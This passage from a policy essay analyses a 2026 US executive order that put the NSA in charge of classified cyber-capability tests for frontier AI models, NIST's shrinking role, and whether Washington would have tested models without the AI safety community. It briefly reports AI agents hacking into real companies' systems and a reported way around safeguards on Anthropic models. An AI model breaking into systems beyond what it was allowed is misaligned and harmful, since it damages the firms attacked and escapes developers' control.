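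4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as banks or power companies, before attackers can exploit them.

Trump explicitly ruled out a compulsory licence or any other requirement for government approval, but companies can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking (Breaking Defense, 2026). In practice this must mainly affect released models, because the NSA can't easily test an unreleased one without its developer's cooperation.

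NIST has only a small role in this. The three lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director, on the tests and the voluntary framework. But Commerce is not among those the NSA director must consult before deciding which models are covered, and Trump did not mention the institute. The law firm Ropes & Gray likewise stressed in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST, would make the final decision.

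The table compares the order with two earlier plans for government testing.

| | Announcement, November 2023 | Lutnick's mandate, June 2025 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | The institute at NIST | The institute at NIST | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the NSA choosing the models |
| Main concerns | Dangerous capabilities, plus discrimination, privacy and watermarking | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign AI | Cyberattacks |
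| Secrecy | Public guidance and testing environments for outside researchers | Unclassified evaluations | Classified benchmarks |
| Developers' participation in testing before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Biden ordered government testing before Trump did. His executive order had left the testing to others, but in a national security memorandum of October 2024 he told the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. He also told the NSA to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. Trump's order resembles the NSA's part of that plan, so wanting classified cyber tests was not unique to an administration that distrusted the safety movement.

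The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks in Biden's and Trump's executive orders are similar, but describes a shift from AI safety, such as giving AI human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. This overstates the contrast, because Biden's order was already largely about weapons and hacking. Nearly everything except the work on hacking did disappear in 2026.

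Three days after the order, Trump also signed a national security memorandum telling defence and intelligence officials to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The memorandum gave the NSA's AI Security Center, which dates from 2023, a role in protecting AI technology and data centres. Wanting to use frontier models gave the national security agencies another reason to study them.

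### Who raised the alarm

The people who pushed for the order were not safety advocates. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) credits Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with warning early about Mythos and helping to finish the order. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that he took his concerns about Mythos and the financial sector to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who had not usually been involved in AI policy. His involvement helps explain the Treasury's prominent role in a cybersecurity order.

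Bessent's role is some of the best evidence that Washington could come to want model testing for its own reasons, because a finance minister who has never read about human extinction can still worry that an AI model could break into banks.

But Bessent was worried about a model whose developer had publicised its dangers. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos because of what it might do in the wrong hands, and safety researchers had helped establish the practice of checking for such abilities before release. A company that didn't check might have released a similar model with less warning, or none. Officials would then have learned about the danger from the first serious attack, and their order might have been harsher but would probably have come later.

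If Anthropic counts as part of the industry, the 2026 order shows only that the government responded to a company's warning. If Anthropic counts as part of the safety community, that community also contributed to the order, which is then much weaker evidence of what Washington would have done on its own.

The government showed how much it valued testers when it acted on a warning from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, about a way to get past the safeguards on Anthropic's latest models, Mythos and Fable. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick imposed export controls that effectively forced Anthropic to take both models offline. *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, by Sy and Hudgins, called the step unprecedented. Cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness.

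Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem. An anonymous US official told Axios that the institute and the NSA judged the changes inadequate, and that Anthropic had to improve them before the models returned on 1 July. Transformer found that the institute had little influence on the decision to restrict the models, but by this account it had some influence on when the restrictions ended. The account comes from this one official, who had reason to make the government's handling of the affair look careful. If the account is accurate, the White House needed the institute's opinion within days of issuing an order that left the institute out.

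The most alarming events of the summer came after Trump's June order, so they can't explain it. In July AI agents broke into real companies' systems, and by the autumn OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had hacked other firms. These disclosures may have influenced what Trump did in September and October, but by then the agencies had already finished the framework he had ordered.

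### Less in public, more in the White House

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the agencies had completed the framework by its deadline, according to a White House official. The tests cover only offensive cyber abilities, and companies choose whether to take part.

Outsiders can't check how good the tests are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA helps to set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. It suggests adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money. The criticism is reasonable, but some secrecy is hard to avoid, because a published list of hacking tests would help developers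 train their models to pass and might give attackers ideas.

NIST kept the photos in its face recognition tests secret but published the results. The new framework has no equivalent published results so far.

At about the same time, the institute suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press. Nobody has publicly explained the halt. The institute had lost its director in July, and the government's most important tests had just become classified, so either might have contributed. Officials might also have wanted to avoid embarrassing American companies. There isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

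In late September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary standards for the industry. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump left the companies and their auditors to carry out the second promise, which is close to what safety researchers mean by keeping AI under control.

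By then Trump had begun to call AI "super intelligence", and by 30 September NIST had changed the title of its main web page on AI to *Super intelligence*. The institute soon had the phrase in its name too. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and keep the United States ahead of other countries. It reports to him and Wiles. He chose four officials to lead it:

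- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence;
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office.

None of the four comes from Commerce or NIST. But the White House did pay the institute some attention. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former officials who knew about the discussions. Critics feared that political appointees would soften the institute's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money.

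Both outcomes are plausible, and they could easily happen together. The report is modest evidence that the White House found the institute's staff useful, since officials rarely take over an office they consider worthless. But the White House may have wanted to control what the institute told the public more than it wanted the institute's tests.

### Is this what Washington would have built alone?

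The 2026 order is some evidence that, without the safety community, the United States would have created a later, secret institute concerned almost entirely with hacking. But the safety community's influence was not all that changed between 2023 and 2026. The community lost most of its access to the White House, and a president who disliked regulation also replaced one who was open to it. Biden's officials might well have acted sooner than Trump's even if no safety researcher had ever spoken to them.

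The episode is fairly strong evidence that the government would have started some form of model testing by the end of 2026 even without the safety community. Lutnick kept the institute when he could have closed it, Bessent wanted to protect the banks, and the NSA already had a use for the models. These motives were independent, and only Bessent's was clearly prompted in large part by a warning from a company close to the safety community.

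When testing would have started is less certain. Trump signed his order 31 months after Raimondo announced the institute, but testing could have started earlier. By June 2025 Lutnick wanted assessments of adversaries' AI, and anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models, so the government could have tested those without negotiating access. But the administration was not eager to act on its worries then. Straight Arrow News reported that in 2025 the NSA and the White House's cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese AI laboratories, but officials who feared stifling innovation stopped it.

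Testing could also have started later. The agencies finished their framework in about 60 days, and they could draw on an institute that had done more than 40 evaluations and already had agreements with five companies. Without that experience, they would have had to learn how to test a frontier model while designing the process, and some developers might have been slower to trust them. June 2026 is therefore a sensible middle estimate for when a government like Trump's would have begun testing, though 2025 and 2027 are both quite possible.

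The order's secrecy is the strongest evidence of Washington's own preferences. Trump's officials already had a civilian testing office, and outside experts had urged them to strengthen it. CNAS (2025) recommended making the institute the government's lead agency on AI risks. Instead, the White House put the NSA in charge of deciding which models to examine. Since it chose the NSA over an experienced civilian office, it very likely would not have built a new one at NIST from nothing.

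The order's narrow focus on hacking is harder to interpret. The institute was already responsible for unclassified tests of biological and chemical risks, so the order's drafters may have seen no need to include them. Without the institute, Trump might have added those tests to the NSA's list or assigned them to the Energy Department. But the order grew out of fears about hacking and the financial system, and no comparable scare about biology seems to have reached the White House that spring. The White House could easily have put off testing for biological weapons risks until something went wrong.

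Tests for loss of control would probably have been missing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed a stronger federal centre partly because researchers had warned about this risk. The administration left the risk out of both Lutnick's mandate and the 2026 order. Even after AI agents had broken into companies that summer, Trump relied on the developers to police it.
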